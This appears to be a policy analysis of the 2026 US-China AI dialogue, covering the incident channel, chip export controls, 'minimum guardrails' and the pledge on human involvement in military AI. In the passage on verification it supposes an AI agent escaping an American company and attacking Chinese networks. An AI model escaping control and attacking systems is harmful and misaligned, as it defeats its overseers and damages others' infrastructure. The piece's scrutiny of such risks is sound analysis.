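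Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel during the pre-summit talks, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what one side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that eight weeks later the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

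US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026).

### Whether the dialogue has met

It has met once if the September session counts. Both governments seem to count it, because both lists refer to the "next" exchange.

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the November session took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November Bessent said at a gala in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the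 two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later the talks were still pending.

Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves on 19 November, but their conversation does not replace a meeting of people who know how to test a model. The only identifiable result of the dialogue so far is the agreement to create the incident channel, and neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

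### Tighter chip rules, then Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Renting had let Chinese developers use chips they could not import. The H200 remained the best Nvidia chip China could buy under license. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

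The same day, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Yicai reported that she objected to closed and exclusive groups and to dividing countries by ideology, but said Washington and Beijing were still in touch about the summit. The summit went ahead, and Xinhua's Chinese-language account includes a general request from Xi that the two sides address each other's trade concerns, but no complaint about chips.

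Afterward Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, so accepting undefined ones is at most a small change of position.

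Bessent announced the other result in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said in one sentence both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version is broader and would bar an armed drone from choosing its own target, while the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation. Either version would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement in Lima, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

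In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and keep AI under human control. The account mentions neither minimum guardrails nor military decisions. Xi's remarks are compatible with what Bessent described, but he had said much the same in September without making any military commitment. The two presidents may have agreed to more in private, but it is hard to hold Beijing to a promise that only Washington has described.

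Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could eventually put some of this in writing.

### What each side could check

| Commitment | Where Americans stated it | Where China stated it | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | White House list, September | Xinhua's list, September | Whether officials meet |
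| Incident channel | White House list, September | Xinhua's list, September | Whether a warning came before or after an incident it noticed itself |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, 10 November, as an expectation | Not in the September list or the November account | Whether the methods work on its own models |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump's NBC interview, 19 November | Not in the November account | Nothing, until someone defines them |
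| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's CNBC interview, 20 November | Only Xi's general remark about human control | Very little |

Under the incident channel, each government can tell when the other has failed to report an incident that crossed the border, but not whether the other has reported everything. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Chinese officials would see the attack and know whether Washington had warned them. They would not learn of an escape that American engineers contained.

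The military commitment is much harder to check. A weapon that waits for human approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and an army could switch between the two by changing its software. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as human involvement, since an officer who approves a list of five hundred targets in one minute is involved in some sense. Eight days after Bessent's interview, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

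The lack of verification may not matter much yet for most of these promises. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs close monitoring when a state could gain a lot by cheating, and a government gains very little by skipping a meeting or withholding a testing method. The promise on military autonomy is the exception, because in a war the side that waits for human approval may lose to the side that does not. Governments would therefore be most tempted to break that promise during a war, when it is most needed.

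### The gap as a reason to talk, or not to

American officials mostly cited the lead as a reason not to accept limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He kept the talks separate from that contest, saying the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

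In his reported remarks in November, Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which would be a reason to talk whoever was ahead. He did not say in those remarks that the American lead had made the talks possible. One could still argue that it did, by giving Washington the confidence to hold them, and Beall had argued in May that American leverage would bring China to the table.

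Chinese commentators offered the opposite explanation. Asia Times reported in July that state media and commentators were saying Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Washington did tighten its controls. But Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before the Shanghai partnerships and before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model that made the gap look like weeks. Those events cannot have produced the agreement, though fear of being overtaken may have made Washington keener to hold the talks.

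Chinese officials avoided ranking the two countries and asked for equal treatment. At the New York gala, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, echoed Bessent's call for "reciprocity" (Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*). The word suits both governments because each can mean something different by it. Bessent was talking about trade and wanted Americans to make more of what they consume. The Chinese term, *duideng*, can also mean equal footing, which Beijing wants in any talks on AI.

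### Not a leader's offer

Nothing the two governments agreed in 2026 resembles Stimson's proposal. The United States kept its models and tightened its control of chips, and China accepted no limit on its AI programs. Washington still allows H200 sales, but it does not make even these conditional on China restraining its AI development.

The written commitments are reciprocal and very limited. They most resemble the incident notices and regular contact that some writers proposed for near-equals, and they include neither a cap on training nor a joint pause. Washington's overall approach, which combines modest talks with tighter export controls, is close to what Beall recommended in May.

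Equal terms could still benefit China more. While American models are ahead, they will probably be the first to fail in new ways. If both governments used the incident channel honestly, most warnings about unfamiliar dangers would go from Washington to Beijing, giving Chinese developers some months to prepare before their own models could fail in the same ways. An exchange of testing methods might be similarly lopsided. These exchanges are the only part of the 2026 arrangements in which the United States might give away something of value, and China would accept no limits in return.

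American officials might also want warnings from Beijing about the misuse of Chinese models. But many of these models are open-weight, and people in any country may misuse them without the Chinese government's knowledge, in which case it could not warn Washington.

The size of the gap is probably not what kept the agreements small and symmetrical, since two administrations reached much the same kind of agreement at very different gaps. The gap was 14 months by Epoch AI's measure when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the Lima agreement followed six months later. In 2026, with the gap roughly half as large, another pair of presidents set up another dialogue and, by Bessent's account, reached a broader understanding about human control.

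### Trade and public alarm

Trade explains the timing better. The American and Chinese trade teams held the first AI session during their own talks, and Bessent, the most prominent American official on the subject, is the Treasury Secretary. In China's list of eight results from the September summit, AI came seventh, after drug enforcement and just before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the presidents also extended a trade truce by two months, but the summit otherwise produced no major breakthroughs. Both governments wanted visible signs of a calmer relationship, and a dialogue on AI required little from either of them.

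This would also explain why the November chip restrictions did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. China had tariffs to settle and a truce to protect. The restrictions may also have had a domestic cause. Reuters reported disagreements within the administration over chip policy after spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive. If that was the reason, the restrictions are poor evidence of a plan to widen the lead before bargaining.

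Public alarm came in time to influence the September summit. Earlier that month a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over safety, and both Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken of slowing down. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to ABC News. Altman and other AI executives briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and Altman attended the state dinner for Xi the next day.

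But alarm cannot explain the dialogue itself, which the presidents had agreed to in May and officials were scheduling by July. The alarm may have helped produce the incident channel, or at least made both leaders want something to announce. It did not persuade Trump to accept rules for American companies. Sarah Kreps told ABC News both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

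The next few weeks may help to distinguish between these explanations. The trade truce expires in January, and Reuters expects its renewal to depend on the Miami meeting. If the truce lapses and the two governments keep meeting about AI, they probably want those talks for their own sake. The AI dialogue was mostly a by-product of the trade talks if it stops when they do.
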